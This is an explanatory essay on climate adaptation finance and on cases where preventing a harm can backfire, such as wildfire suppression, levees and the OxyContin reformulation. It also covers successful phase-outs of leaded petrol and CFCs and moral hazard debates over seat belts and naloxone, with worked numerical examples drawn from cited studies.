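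The shortfall does not show that adaptation could replace emissions cuts, either. *Adaptation to Global Warming* (2010) points out that climate models are poor at predicting what will happen in a particular region. Without knowing which adaptations a place will need, nobody can say they will be cheaper or easier than cutting emissions. The paper treats this ignorance as a strong argument for doing both.

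### Losses from the weather we already have

Even if mitigation had succeeded completely and the climate had never changed, hurricanes would still strike New Orleans and Bangladesh would still flood. Pielke and colleagues thought this was the most neglected part of the problem. After Hurricane Katrina devastated New Orleans in 2005, people argued about whether global warming had contributed, although scientists had known for decades that such a disaster was coming. Cutting emissions would not have changed the city's exposure or the poverty of many of its residents.

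In the Philippines, officials had begun to plan for a sea rising by one to three millimetres a year. In the same areas, people were pumping out so much groundwater that the land was sinking by several centimetres a year, and in some spots by more than ten. Sea level is now rising faster, by over four millimetres a year on average worldwide, but where land is sinking by centimetres a year, controlling groundwater pumping still matters much more for the next few decades.

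Another example is a study of malaria, which found that the number of people at risk would double by 2080 without any climate change, and that climate change would add at most 7%. This example is weaker because it counts people at risk rather than people who fall ill, and because it relies on a single projection that far ahead. The general argument is also stronger for some dangers than for others. Sinking land and careless building explain a lot about floods but much less about a heatwave hotter than any on record, and the amount of warming matters more the further one looks ahead. Still, the argument establishes that a good deal of adaptation would be worth paying for even if the climate were stable.

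That conclusion is in tension with the Convention's definition of climate change, which covers only change caused by human activity altering the atmosphere. In *Misdefining "climate change"* (2005), Pielke argued that this definition biases policy against adaptation. Suppose, for example, that warming raises the riverside town's yearly chance of a serious flood from 10% to 12%, and its expected yearly loss from $10 million to $12 million. Waterproofing the houses would halve the loss, saving $6 million a year, but only $1 million of that saving would come from the extra floods caused by warming. If the work costs $3 million a year, the town should do it. A fund that counts only the damage from climate change would refuse to pay, because it would weigh the $3 million cost against a benefit of only $1 million.

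### Does adaptation save lives?

The best-known success is in Bangladesh. The cyclone of 1970 killed between 300,000 and 500,000 people there, and another in 1991 killed about 140,000. Cyclone Sidr, about as strong as the 1991 storm, killed an estimated 3,400 to 4,300 in 2007, even though the population had roughly doubled since 1970. By then the country had built thousands of raised concrete shelters, improved its forecasts, and trained volunteers to carry warnings from village to village. *Reduced death rates from cyclones in Bangladesh* (Haque, Hashizume and colleagues, 2012) puts the fall in deaths at more than a hundredfold.

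Not all of that fall is due to adaptation. Paul (*Why relatively fewer people died?*, 2009) compared Sidr with the 1991 cyclone and found that part of the difference in deaths came from the storms themselves, including how long the surge lasted and when and where it came ashore. A comparison within a single storm avoids this problem. After the 1991 cyclone, Bern and colleagues (*Risk factors for mortality in the Bangladesh cyclone of 1991*, 1993) surveyed 1,123 people in 45 clusters of housing. Nearly 22% of those who had not reached a concrete or brick building died, while everyone who had reached one survived. People who got to shelter may have been fitter or lived closer, but this is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

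Heat is harder to study because death certificates rarely list it. Researchers have to estimate how many people would have died in normal weather and subtract that from the number who did die. France introduced a national heat plan after a heatwave in August 2003 killed about 15,000 people. For the next major heatwave, in July 2006, Fouillet, Rey and colleagues (2008), in *Has the impact of heat waves on mortality changed in France since the European heat wave of summer 2003?*, estimated the expected toll from the relationship between temperature and deaths from 1975 to 2003. Their model predicted 6,452 extra deaths, but there were about 2,065. The difference of about 4,400 reflects everything that changed in those three years, including public fear of heat after 2003 as well as the plan.

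Ahmedabad, in western India, adopted a heat plan in 2013, with public warnings, training for medical staff and coordination between city agencies. *Building Resilience to Climate Change* (Hess et al., 2018) compared the summers of 2014 and 2015 with those of 2007 to 2010 and estimated that the city avoided 1,190 deaths a year. The uncertainty range is 162 to 2,218, so the plan probably helped, but the size of its effect is uncertain.

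Warnings alone seem to do less. Weinberger and colleagues (2018), in *Effectiveness of National Weather Service heat alerts in preventing mortality in 20 US cities*, compared days with heat alerts to similarly hot days without them. In most cities, they found no sign that the alerts reduced deaths. Philadelphia was an exception, with a death rate about 4% lower on alert days. Perhaps too few people elsewhere responded by checking on elderly neighbours or opening cooled buildings.

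The evidence is therefore strongest for measures that physically separate people from the danger, and weaker for those that mainly inform them. It is mostly about deaths. A cyclone shelter does not protect crops and houses, and Sidr still destroyed many of them. Projections deserve more caution than any of these studies. Global Issues' *'The world is not ready'* (2026) reports the World Health Organization's estimate that six measures could save 1.6 million lives a year, but these include cleaner household fuels, which would save lives by reducing smoke whether or not the climate changed.

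### Needs and money

UNEP's 2026 *Adaptation Gap Report* estimates that developing countries will need about $305 billion a year by 2035 to adapt. In 2024, the governments of richer countries gave them between $28.2 billion and $31.7 billion for adaptation, about a tenth of that need and only $1 billion more than in 2023 (allAfrica, 2026). Funding for the least developed countries and small island states has fallen since 2022.

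At COP30, the UN climate conference held in Brazil in 2025, countries called for adaptation finance to triple by 2035. UNEP calculates that this would bring in $85–120 billion a year and cover 20–29% of needs. Those percentages match the figure of $420 billion for needs in 2035 that Reuters (2026) also gives in *Rich countries fall far short on climate adaptation funding, UN says*. That figure is probably higher than the $305 billion estimate, of which $120 billion would be 39%, because of inflation.

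Estimates of how much adaptation finance developing countries need depend on the method used. According to Climate Adaptation Platform's *Adaptation Gap Report Sees Finance Gap in Developing Countries*, the previous edition of UNEP's report gave a range of $310–365 billion. The lower figure came from cost models and the higher one from what countries had requested in their own plans. The higher figure may be inflated, since countries hoping for money have some reason to ask for a lot. On the other hand, the $305 billion estimate leaves out what private companies will need to spend, which could almost double it. The gap is so large that no plausible correction to these estimates would close it.

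A general shortage of climate finance doesn't explain the gap. Climate Solutions News' *Global Climate Finance Hits $1.9tn a Year* (2026) reports that total climate finance rose by 32%, to an average of $1.9 trillion a year in 2023 and 2024, while adaptation plans stalled for lack of money. That total covers much more than aid from rich countries to poor ones, so it is not directly comparable with figures for that aid. Under the Paris Agreement, the money that rich countries provide is meant to be balanced between mitigation and adaptation, but more still goes to cutting emissions, as Carbon Brief's *Five charts which explain the 'gap' in finance for climate adaptation* (2025) notes.

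Part of the reason is that mitigation and adaptation differ in who benefits. If Germany pays for a solar farm in Kenya, the avoided emissions help Germany a little. If it pays for a flood barrier there, the barrier helps only Kenyans, and Germany's reasons to pay are generosity, a sense of responsibility or a wish for stability abroad. Pielke and colleagues complained in 2007 that the climate regime would pay for global environmental benefits but not local ones. The places with the most to gain from adaptation are often the least able to pay for it.

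Private investors can't easily fill the gap, because most flood barriers, unlike solar farms, produce nothing to sell. UNEP's 2025 report estimated that each dollar spent on coastal protection prevents $14 of damage, but the savings are spread over thousands of households that won't be charged for it. The Mail & Guardian put private spending on adaptation at about $5 billion a year and reported that it might reach $50 billion with the right public support. UNEP now expects private money to close only 15–20% of the gap in public measures. Much private money goes to companies' own needs, and developing countries ultimately pay for some of the rest.

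Poor countries also struggle to obtain the money that does exist. UNEP describes weak coordination between ministries and levels of government, which leaves plans unimplemented. Applications can be too complex for a small administration. The UN's new fund for loss and damage, which helps countries after harm has occurred, received requests for $2.8 billion in its first round and had $342 million to give.

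The old view that adaptation is needed because mitigation failed also survives in how people ask for money. In his 2008 letter to *The Economist*, Pielke predicted that adaptation would remain an afterthought as long as funders saw it as a result of that failure, and suggested paying for it as part of ordinary development. He has a point, since a cyclone shelter is useful in any climate. But developing countries have reason to resist, because if rich countries caused the warming, they owe the money as compensation, and funding adaptation through development would make it too easy for them to relabel existing aid.

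The most recent negotiations, at COP31 in Antalya in November 2026, ended without the planned political agreement or a decision on a proposed $120 billion target for adaptation, according to Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026). The EU, the UK and several vulnerable countries rejected the draft, which lacked clear references to curbing fossil fuels or increasing climate finance. Writing for the advocacy group Third World Network, Chatterjee and Kung blame the EU for insisting on the fossil fuel language, and say that many developing countries would have accepted the text despite its weakness on finance (*'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, 2026).

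Delegates did agree to move the Adaptation Fund from the Kyoto Protocol to the Paris Agreement and approved further work on a set of adaptation indicators, as Hürriyet Daily News' *COP31 reaches agreement on 36 issues despite final pact deadlock* reports. The indicators address the difficulty of comparing adaptation projects. A tonne of carbon dioxide is the same everywhere, so a donor can compare the mitigation from a wind farm in Morocco with that from a forest in Peru. Nobody has found an equivalent unit for the benefits of adaptation, such as protecting a village from flooding.

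## How can trying to prevent a harm make it worse?

Some preventive measures backfire, which means the harm ends up larger than it would have been without them. A measure fails if the harm ends up about as large. Emission cuts have been too small and too slow, but they haven't made the world hotter. Comparing the harm with its level before a measure began can mislead, because a harm that was already growing may keep growing even under a useful policy. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the measure, and most of the disagreement over the cases below is about how to estimate it.

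Prevention can let a hazard build up, so that the event is worse when it comes, as with wildfire suppression. It can draw more people and property into the hazard's path, as with levees. It can also push people from an established harm into a more dangerous one, as with the 2010 reformulation of the painkiller OxyContin. All three examples are well studied. Fighting fires and changing a pill are mitigation. A levee is adaptation, but it belongs here because it works by preventing floods, and people then treat the land behind it as safe.

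### Fires that crews can't put out

In 1935 the US Forest Service adopted the "10 a.m. policy", which required crews to control every fire by 10 a.m. on the day after it was reported. The agency dropped the rule in the 1970s, but crews still attack most fires immediately. According to *The fire suppression bias*, the Forest Service stops nearly 99% of fires before they reach 300 acres (121 hectares), and the rest account for 98% of the area burned.

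Putting out forest fires can make later fires worse, which foresters call the fire suppression paradox. Many dry forests in the western United States used to burn every decade or two, in low fires that cleared out needles, brush and saplings and left most of the big trees alive. When crews put these fires out, the fuel builds up. Eventually a fire starts on a hot, windy day when no crew can stop it, and it burns through decades of fuel.

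Suppressing forest fires lets fuel build up, but this increases average damage only if damage rises faster than in proportion to fuel. Suppose a forest gains one unit of fuel a year and each fire burns all of it. If damage is proportional to fuel, a fire every ten years does 10 units of damage and a fire every fifty years does 50. Both average 1 unit a year, so suppression neither reduces nor increases average damage. If damage instead rises with the square of the fuel, a fire every ten years does 100 units, or 10 a year, while a fire every fifty years does 2,500, or 50 a year. In that case, preventing four out of five fires makes the average damage five times as large.

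Dry pine forests are probably closer to the second case, because a fire that stays on the ground spares mature trees, while a fire with enough fuel to climb into the treetops kills them. Some high mountain forests have always burned rarely and severely, so a few decades of fire suppression will have changed them much less.

In *Fire suppression makes wildfires more severe and accentuates impacts of climate change*, Kreider, Higuera and colleagues (2024) studied how putting out fires can make the remaining ones more severe on average, even if no fuel accumulates. Crews can put out a fire spreading slowly through the undergrowth in mild weather, but not one spreading quickly through the treetops in high wind. The fires that people experience are therefore disproportionately severe. Kreider and colleagues call this the "suppression bias". They used a simulation to measure it because there are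 almost no real landscapes where nobody fights fires to use for comparison.

Each simulated fire started on a random day in a 150-day season, with its own wind and moisture. The researchers ran the same fire under five policies. The first was no suppression. In the next three, crews arrived after four hours, two hours or one hour and put out mild fires more easily than intense ones. Under the fifth, which the researchers call "progressive" by analogy with income tax, crews left mild fires mostly alone and worked hardest on more intense ones. They repeated this at 25 levels of dryness and 25 levels of fuel, simulating 5 million fires for each range. Since the weather and fuel were identical in each comparison, any difference came from the suppression policy.

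Under the most aggressive fire suppression policy, the share of each fire that burned at high severity was more than twice as large as with no suppression. Average severity rose by 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 3, about as much as from 102 years of drying under a high-emissions climate scenario. The largest 1% of fires accounted for 91% of the burned area, compared with 4% without suppression. The progressive policy lowered the high-severity share by 15–17%.

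Crews in the model raise the average severity of fires by putting out the mild ones, not by making any given day's fire burn hotter, so these results alone don't show that suppression backfires. Suppose 90 mild fires each do 1 unit of damage and 10 severe ones each do 20, for a total of 290 and an average of 2.9. If crews put out every mild fire, the average rises to 20, but the total falls to 200. Kreider and colleagues acknowledge that suppression reduces the total area burned. *How Fire History, Fire Suppression Practices and Climate Change Affect Wildfire Regimes* reports that strong, active firefighting could reduce that area by up to about 89% in simulated Mediterranean landscapes.

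As the simulated climate dried, burned area grew by 5.0% a year under the most aggressive suppression policy and by 1.8% a year without suppression, so it doubled every 14 years instead of every 39. Burned area under the aggressive policy started from a much smaller base, but its rapid growth can still do harm if people chose where to live based on the years with little fire.

The argument that suppression increases total damage therefore depends on fuel buildup. Mild fires do some good by clearing fuel, but the model omits this benefit because its earlier fires have no effect on later ones. Kreider and colleagues think the omission makes their estimates conservative. That seems right for dry forests, where crews put out the mild fires that would have cleared fuel and made the next severe fire less destructive.

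The obvious remedy is to let more fires burn in mild weather, away from houses, and to light some deliberately. This is hard to do because it means more days of light smoke, it isn't always safe or practical, and much of the public expects crews to put out every fire. Managers are also blamed if a fire they let burn escapes, but not if putting fires out leaves the forest slightly thicker.

Reflecting sunlight to cool the planet could build up a future hazard in the same way. If people kept emitting carbon dioxide in the meantime, the gas would accumulate without the usual warming. If the reflecting then stopped, much of the postponed warming would arrive within a decade or two.

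### Building behind the levee

The American geographer Gilbert White wrote in *Human Adjustment to Floods* (1945) that "flood losses are largely acts of man". He thought the United States relied too heavily on levees and dams while people kept moving onto floodplains. Flood protection tends to attract building, which researchers now call the "levee effect". A levee keeps out the small, frequent floods that would deter buyers, but not the largest ones.

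The riverside town shows how this can increase losses. Its barrier halved the yearly chance of a flood to 5% and the expected loss from $10 million to $5 million. Suppose the land behind the barrier now looks safe, and over thirty years developers add 1,500 houses to the original 1,000, all of the same value. A flood that overtops the barrier then does $250 million of damage instead of $100 million, and the expected loss is

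0.05 × $250 million = $12.5 million a year

The town now floods half as often, but its expected loss is 25% higher. Its losses also vary more from year to year, with the standard deviation rising from $30 million to about $54 million. In general, the expected loss rises whenever the value at risk grows by a larger factor than the probability falls. Here the value at risk has grown to 2.5 times its earlier level, while the probability has only halved.

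Whether the barrier has backfired depends on how much the town would have grown without it. If developers would have built 1,000 more houses anyway, the unprotected town would have 2,000 houses and an expected loss of $20 million, so the barrier has saved $7.5 million a year even though losses are higher than when it was built. If nobody would have built on an unprotected floodplain, the expected loss would have stayed at $10 million, so the barrier has made things worse.

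*A Flood of Construction* (Georgic and Klaiber, 2022) estimates that new levees raised the rate of housing construction by more than 50%, based on a comparison of rates before and after levees were built with rates in areas that had none. The effect shrank over time but lasted for decades. *Quantifying the interplay between levee construction and urban expansion within the floodplains* reports a similar pattern across the United States, using thousands of levee systems and about 70 years of land-use data. After a levee was built, construction in the protected floodplain sped up more than in the surrounding area, especially in the central and western parts of the country.

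Neither comparison is an experiment. Governments tend to build levees where they expect a town to grow, so some of the building might have happened anyway. Comparing the same places before and after a levee is built reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Still, the evidence that levees attract building is good.

More building behind levees doesn't necessarily increase total losses. An increase of about 50% in the rate of building isn't enough to cancel a halving of the flood risk. In the example, that is the difference between 1,000 new houses and 1,500, and the barrier still saved money. The levee loses that advantage only if something else also goes wrong. For example, water that breaks through a levee can be deep and fast, and the levee can then stop it from draining away. If a flood destroyed 80% of the value of the houses instead of half, the expected loss behind the barrier would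 be $20 million, the same as with no barrier. Households behind a new levee also buy less flood insurance, which leaves more of them unable to rebuild.

Nicholas Pinter, an earth scientist, told UC Davis that a worthwhile levee should protect something concentrated, valuable and already there. The two versions of the riverside town differ on the last condition. If the houses already exist, the levee can attract more of them but starts with a large benefit. If it encloses farmland, most of what it eventually protects will have been built because of the levee. Pinter's example of a mistake is the levee at Natomas, a low-lying part of Sacramento. He called it a "field-of-dreams" levee, after the film in which a man builds a baseball field hoping that players will come.

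A higher total expected loss may be worth accepting. Each household in the enlarged town faces an expected loss of $5,000 a year, half what the original residents faced, and 1,500 more families have somewhere to live. That could be a reasonable bargain if residents know the risk and pay for it themselves. It is less reasonable if taxpayers elsewhere pay for the rebuilding, or if buyers believed the levee had removed the risk. Towns can keep most of the benefit by limiting what people build behind the levee or by requiring raised floors.

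### From OxyContin to heroin

OxyContin pills release a large dose of oxycodone, an opioid, over twelve hours. People who misused them crushed them to get the whole dose at once. In August 2010 the maker, Purdue Pharma, began shipping only a new version that was hard to crush or dissolve. Reported misuse of OxyContin fell by about 40% over the next four years, while heroin deaths, which had been fairly steady for a decade, more than tripled, from 1.0 to 3.4 per 100,000 people.

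Alpert, Powell and Pacula (2018), in *Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes*, tested whether the reformulation of OxyContin caused the rise in heroin deaths. The new pill was introduced nationwide at once, which left no unaffected group for comparison, so they compared states with different rates of OxyContin misuse. The share of people misusing it before 2010 ranged from 0.26% in Illinois to 1.15% in Rhode Island. If the reformulation pushed people towards heroin, heroin deaths should have risen most in states with high misuse, such as Rhode Island.

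Before OxyContin was reformulated in 2010, a state's rate of OxyContin misuse had almost no relationship to its heroin deaths (the correlation was 0.019), and heroin deaths followed nearly identical trends in states with high and low misuse. Afterwards the trends diverged. In the simplest version of the analysis, a state with misuse one standard deviation above average had an extra 0.5 heroin deaths per 100,000 by 2013, compared with a usual rate of about 1 before the reformulation. Misuse of painkillers in general did not predict a rise, which suggests that the cause was specific to OxyContin. Extending the pattern to the whole country, Alpert and colleagues attribute up to 80% of the growth in heroin deaths between 2010 and 2013 to the reformulation. They found no net change in total overdose deaths.

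Evans, Lieber and Power (2018), in *How the Reformulation of OxyContin Ignited the Heroin Epidemic*, used a statistical procedure to find the month when the trend in heroin deaths changed. It was September 2010, the month after the old OxyContin pills disappeared. The change was largest in states that had both high oxycodone use and an established heroin market, where switching would have been easiest. They concluded that each opioid death prevented was replaced by a heroin death.

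At that point the reformulation looked like a failure, but it hadn't clearly made the harm worse. There was also reason to hope it would do better with time. In a summary by the American Economic Association, Alpert suggested that although existing users had switched to heroin, a pill that was harder to abuse might stop other people from starting.

Powell and Pacula (2021), in *The Evolving Consequences of OxyContin Reformulation on Drug Overdoses*, followed the same states until 2017 and found the opposite. Deaths from synthetic opioids, mainly illegally made fentanyl, began to rise faster in the high-misuse states in 2013. Deaths involving cocaine later did the same, mostly among people who had also taken fentanyl. More people in those states also entered heroin treatment for the first time, which is hard to reconcile with fewer people starting. Powell and Pacula argue that the reformulation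 enlarged the illegal market and that suppliers met the new demand with fentanyl, which was cheaper and much stronger. They estimate that the reformulation raised the national overdose rate by 14% in 2013 and more than doubled it by 2017, adding 11.6 deaths per 100,000.

If that is right, the policy had merely failed after three years but had backfired badly after seven. The 2017 figure is less secure than the earlier findings, though. It comes from comparing the real country with an imaginary one in which nobody had misused OxyContin, when in fact every state had some misuse. Overdose deaths in that imaginary country fall after 2010, and Powell and Pacula say this may be the result of extrapolating too far. Fentanyl also spread first in eastern states, where dealers sold a powdered heroin that it mixes with easily, and several of the states with the most OxyContin misuse are in the east.

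The main objection to this account is that OxyContin made up less of the market than most people assumed. In *The OxyContin Reformulation Revisited*, Zhang and Guth (2021) used newly released records of every oxycodone sale from 2006 to 2014. OxyContin accounted for only 3% of the oxycodone pills sold between 2006 and 2012, or about 20% of the total after adjusting for strength. Most of the rest was generic oxycodone, which people could still crush. In cities with high OxyContin misuse, generic pills replaced about 68% of the lost OxyContin sales. Zhang and Guth found that the reformulation had no overall effect on heroin deaths, which later rose in places where generic oxycodone had been popular. When they left generics out of the analysis, they got the earlier result.

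Two later papers also suggest that other pills played a larger role in the shift to illegal opioids. Graham, de New and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the OxyContin Reformulation*, studied Opana ER, a similar high-dose painkiller that people could still crush. By January 2012, growth in its use had offset about 41% of the fall in OxyContin use. Its maker changed the pill the next month, and states where it had been popular then saw a further shift to heroin. They estimate that if the crushable Opana ER had left the market at the same time as the old OxyContin, the growth in heroin deaths up to 2016 would have been as much as 33% smaller. Lundstrom, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing the effects of decreasing prescription opioid shipments*, found that the shift to illegal opioids in West Virginia matched the start of the decline in total pill shipments, in the third quarter of 2011,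 better than it matched the reformulation date. Their study covers only one state, and the closer match in timing doesn't establish a cause.

These objections cast more doubt on whether the reformulated pill caused harm than on whether restricting legal pills can push people to more dangerous drugs. Graham and colleagues describe people moving from one pill to another and then to heroin as each pill became harder to misuse. Lundstrom and colleagues also suspect that shrinking supplies of legal pills sent people to the illegal market, so they mostly disagree about which restriction was responsible. Zhang and Guth disagree more fundamentally, because they find no effect on deaths in either direction. None of these studies finds that the new pill reduced overdose deaths overall. There is therefore good evidence that it failed, and it likely caused some of the rise in heroin deaths, but the size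 of the later damage is uncertain.

A measure can also fail because it targets the wrong thing. *Reframing the Overdose Crisis* reports that when Canada debated making tamper-resistant pills compulsory, critics pointed out that most opioid deaths there did not involve crushing or injecting pills. Such a rule could do little good even if nobody switched to another drug.

Drug researchers call the wider pattern the "balloon effect", because squeezing a balloon in one place makes it bulge in another. Producers can cause it as well as users. Alpert and colleagues note that when governments restricted the ingredients of methamphetamine, prices rose only briefly before producers turned to unregulated ingredients. Some opponents of restricting AI models expect the same to happen with AI. But a drug supply doesn't always recover at once. *Decreasing fentanyl concentrations in urinalysis results for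 methadone treatment admissions* found that fentanyl levels in people entering a Chicago treatment programme fell each year from 2023 to 2025, while overdose deaths were falling nationally. That fits other work suggesting that the fentanyl supply was disrupted, though data from a single clinic can't establish this.

### Making drug use less deadly

Another response, adaptation, is to accept that some people will keep using drugs and to reduce the damage. Needle exchanges give people sterile syringes so that they don't share used ones, and test strips show whether a drug contains fentanyl. Naloxone reverses an overdose, though whether having it on hand encourages drug use is disputed. These measures don't make the drug harder to get, so they don't give people a reason to switch to a worse one.

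Banning needle exchanges can help HIV spread by making it harder for people who inject drugs to get clean needles. In 2015, health officials in Scott County, Indiana, found about 180 people with new HIV infections, most of whom had injected the opioid in Opana ER. State law had prohibited needle exchanges. After the governor declared an emergency and allowed one, new infections fell sharply, although testing and HIV treatment expanded at the same time and surely helped.

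But needle exchanges do little about the danger of switching from a pill of known dose to a powder of unknown strength. Treatment with methadone or buprenorphine addresses this danger more directly, because it replaces an illegal opioid with a safer one of known strength. Graham and colleagues recommend that governments consider the likely substitutes before making a pill harder to abuse, and steer people towards drugs like methadone and buprenorphine. In the United States, the new pill came out without any such plan on the scale required.

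### When controlling the source works

Many attempts to control a danger at its source have worked without any of these effects. Refiners began adding lead to petrol in the 1920s to stop engines from knocking, and the exhaust damaged children's brains. US regulators began forcing the amount down in the 1970s. By about 1990 the average level of lead in Americans' blood had fallen by more than three-quarters, mostly because of the change in petrol, though removing lead solder from food cans also helped. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in 2021.

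The Montreal Protocol of 1987 restricted chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases in refrigerators and spray cans that were destroying the ozone layer. Countries have since phased out about 99% of the substances it covers. Scientists expect ozone to return to its 1980 level around 2040 over most of the world and around 2066 over Antarctica.

The outcome depends on how many people can supply whatever users turn to next, not on how many make the original product. A handful of large chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, and by the end a single firm made nearly all the lead additive for cars. OxyContin also had only one legal producer, Purdue, which removed the old pill from the whole country almost overnight. But the suppliers users could turn to next included several makers of generic pills, as well as heroin dealers.

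People also had substitutes they didn't mind using. Drivers wanted an engine that ran smoothly, and refiners could provide that without lead. People didn't care which gas was in the fridge. OxyContin users had substitutes too, but the ones they could get were at least as dangerous. So the substitute people will choose has to be less harmful than the original.

Even the successful phase-outs of leaded gasoline and CFCs shifted some harm elsewhere. Some US refiners replaced lead with an additive called MTBE, which leaked from storage tanks into groundwater. Many manufacturers replaced CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons, which don't deplete the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases. These new problems were smaller than the old ones, and governments could deal with them because they knew who the producers were. In 2016, governments amended the Montreal Protocol to cut hydrofluorocarbons.

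Finally, the controls on CFCs didn't cause a hazard to build up, whereas putting out a forest fire leaves unburned fuel that can make a later fire more destructive.

| Danger | Who could supply the original or a replacement | Likely replacement | Does the hazard build up under control? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaded petrol | Refiners, whom regulators already knew | Other ways to stop knocking, less harmful overall | No |
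| CFCs | A few large chemical companies | Other gases, less harmful to ozone | No |
| OxyContin | Other drug companies and illegal dealers | Generic pills, heroin, later fentanyl | No, but the illegal market may grow |
| Wildfire | Lightning and anyone with a match | None | Yes, as fuel |

The CFC ban was also easier to enforce than a ban on heroin, because illegal producers released a gas that instruments could detect hundreds of kilometres away. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years, and they traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell after the Chinese government cracked down.

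Two successes can't prove that these conditions are necessary or sufficient, especially since both are famous because they worked. But the conditions do help explain the record on climate change. Carbon left in the ground doesn't become more dangerous, and solar and wind power are much less harmful than coal. Some factories do move to countries with weaker rules, but most estimates suggest that this cancels only part of the cut in emissions. Emissions are hard to cut because nearly every household and business on Earth burns fossil fuels or buys something from someone who does. Under those conditions, we would expect mitigation to be slow and incomplete, as it has been, but not to backfire.

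## Does preparing for a harm weaken the will to prevent it?

Slow and incomplete mitigation increases the need for adaptation, but some critics think governments are slow to cut emissions partly because adaptation makes climate change look tolerable. Peter Sutoris, an environmental anthropologist, argues this in Undark (2025), describing adaptation as a tool that wealthy countries use to "manage and postpone politically uncomfortable realities". In his view, they found it easy to recommend because the worst losses were far away, in places like Bangladesh, Mozambique and the Marshall Islands. Rich countries can pay for flood defences and insurance, while poor ones, which did least to cause the warming, mostly can't. He warns against retreating into "illusions of adaptation", because for people whose islands are disappearing, adapting means losing their homeland.

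The objection doesn't depend on anyone arguing for adaptation alone. A reader replied under the essay that nobody does, which is mostly true. Suppose a rich country's emissions will cause a loss of 60 at home and another 60 on a low-lying atoll that no wall can protect. The country can halve both losses by spending 25 on cutting emissions, and it does so because this saves it 30 at home. Then engineers offer it sea walls for 10, which would reduce its own loss by two-thirds. With the walls in place, cutting emissions would save it only 10, so it builds the walls and drops the cuts.

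| Rich country's policy | Cost to the rich country, including its losses | Loss on the atoll | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emission cuts only | 55 | 30 | 85 |
| Sea walls only | 30 | 60 | 90 |
| Both | 45 | 30 | 75 |

The walls leave the rich country 25 better off and the atoll 30 worse off. The problem arises because the country deciding how much to emit no longer suffers much from its emissions, not because anyone has misjudged the danger or become complacent. The walls are still worth building, since the total is lowest with both measures.

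Economists call it moral hazard when people take less care to prevent a loss because something protects them from its consequences. Spending less on mitigation after adapting can be reasonable, since the two are partly substitutes. It becomes a problem when somebody else bears the remaining loss, or when people think they are safer than they are.

The objection also combines the claim that individuals take more risks once they are protected with the political claim that a public or government that prepares for a danger will then do less to prevent it. Even if drivers speed up when they wear seat belts, we learn little from that about whether a parliament that pays for sea walls will vote against a carbon tax.

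### Seat belts and careless driving

In the mid to late 1960s, the US government required carmakers to fit seat belts, padded instrument panels, energy-absorbing steering columns and other safety features, as Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't* recounts. The economist Sam Peltzman used the trend from before these rules to predict how many people would have died without them, and found that about as many had died anyway. His most confident conclusion, in a 1975 passage quoted in the Fraser Institute's *Regulation* (2023), was that "auto safety regulation has not affected the highway death rate". He thought drivers who felt safer drove less carefully, so fewer people died inside cars and more died outside them. This is now called the Peltzman effect. The abstract of Peltzman's *Regulation of Automobile Safety* (1975) is more cautious, describing the evidence as broadly consistent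 with "some increase in driver risk-taking".

Peltzman related trends in published death figures to economic and other variables, according to Robertson (1977) in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*. So many things affect national trends that this is a weak way to isolate the effect of one set of rules. Seat belt laws allowed a better test, because US states adopted them at different times from December 1984 onwards. Cohen and Einav (2003), in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, compared all 50 states and the District of Columbia between 1983 and 1997. They looked separately at deaths among pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, because seat belts don't protect these people and their deaths should rise if belts make drivers careless.

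People are more likely to buckle up when driving is dangerous, so simply comparing belt use with deaths makes belts look as if they cause crashes. Cohen and Einav therefore counted only the changes in belt use that seat belt laws had caused. They found that each extra percentage point of belt use saved about 136 lives a year, with no significant change in deaths outside cars. Without this correction, they reproduced some of the earlier results that seemed to support Peltzman.

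Seat belt laws saved fewer lives than the government expected. Cohen and Einav estimated that raising seat belt use from 68% to 90% would save 1,500 to 3,000 lives a year, while the official estimate was 5,536. Careless driving could in principle explain some of the shortfall, but it should also have killed more pedestrians.

Anderson, Liang and Sabia (2022), in *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities*, reproduced these results and added 22 years of data. Laws that let police stop a driver just for not wearing a belt reduced deaths among people in cars by 5–9%. Most of their estimates again showed no effect on people outside. A few did show an increase, mainly when they gave more weight to states with larger populations, so some drivers may well have become less careful. But it would take a lot of careless driving to cancel the benefit. In the years that Cohen and Einav studied, about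 35,000 people in cars and 5,000 people outside them died each year. A fall of 5–9% among the first group is 1,750 to 3,150 lives, so deaths among the second would have to rise by 35–63%. (Any extra crashes that killed the careless drivers themselves are already in the 5–9%.)

Protection seems to change behaviour more in some other settings. *The Moral Hazard of Lifesaving Innovations* (Doleac and Mukherjee, 2018) cites one study that found car insurance causes a large increase in traffic deaths, and another that found HIV treatment more than doubled patients' number of sexual partners. Treated patients were also healthier, so reduced fear may not explain the whole increase. Still, we can't generalise from the seat belt results to every kind of protection.

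### The dispute over naloxone

A bitter recent argument about moral hazard concerns naloxone, the drug that reverses opioid overdoses. Until the 2010s most Americans needed their own prescription to get it, and many people feared legal trouble for giving it to someone else. States then passed laws that removed these obstacles. Critics, including the governor of Maine, objected that protection from fatal overdoses would encourage drug use.

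Doleac and Mukherjee compared cities before and after their states passed these laws, using monthly data up to 2015. They found 15% more opioid-related emergency room visits, 30% more opioid-related theft and no overall change in opioid deaths. In the Midwest, deaths rose by 14%. They concluded that naloxone had led people to use opioids more often or more dangerously, which cancelled out the lives it saved.

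Rees, Sabia and colleagues (2017), in *With a Little Help from My Friends*, had found almost the opposite. Using each state's yearly death records from 1999 to 2014, they estimated that the laws reduced opioid deaths by 9–11% without increasing recreational use of prescription painkillers. McClellan, Lambdin and colleagues (2018) also found no increase in non-medical opioid use, and 14% fewer overdose deaths in states with the laws.

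Emergency visits could rise under naloxone laws even if people became no more reckless. People revived with naloxone are supposed to go to hospital, as critics told the health writer Jan Greene, so visits should rise if the laws are working. People who survive may also keep using drugs as before, and some will overdose again. Doleac and Mukherjee acknowledge that they can't separate these repeat overdoses from moral hazard. It would be strange to count them against naloxone, since the alternative is that these people die.

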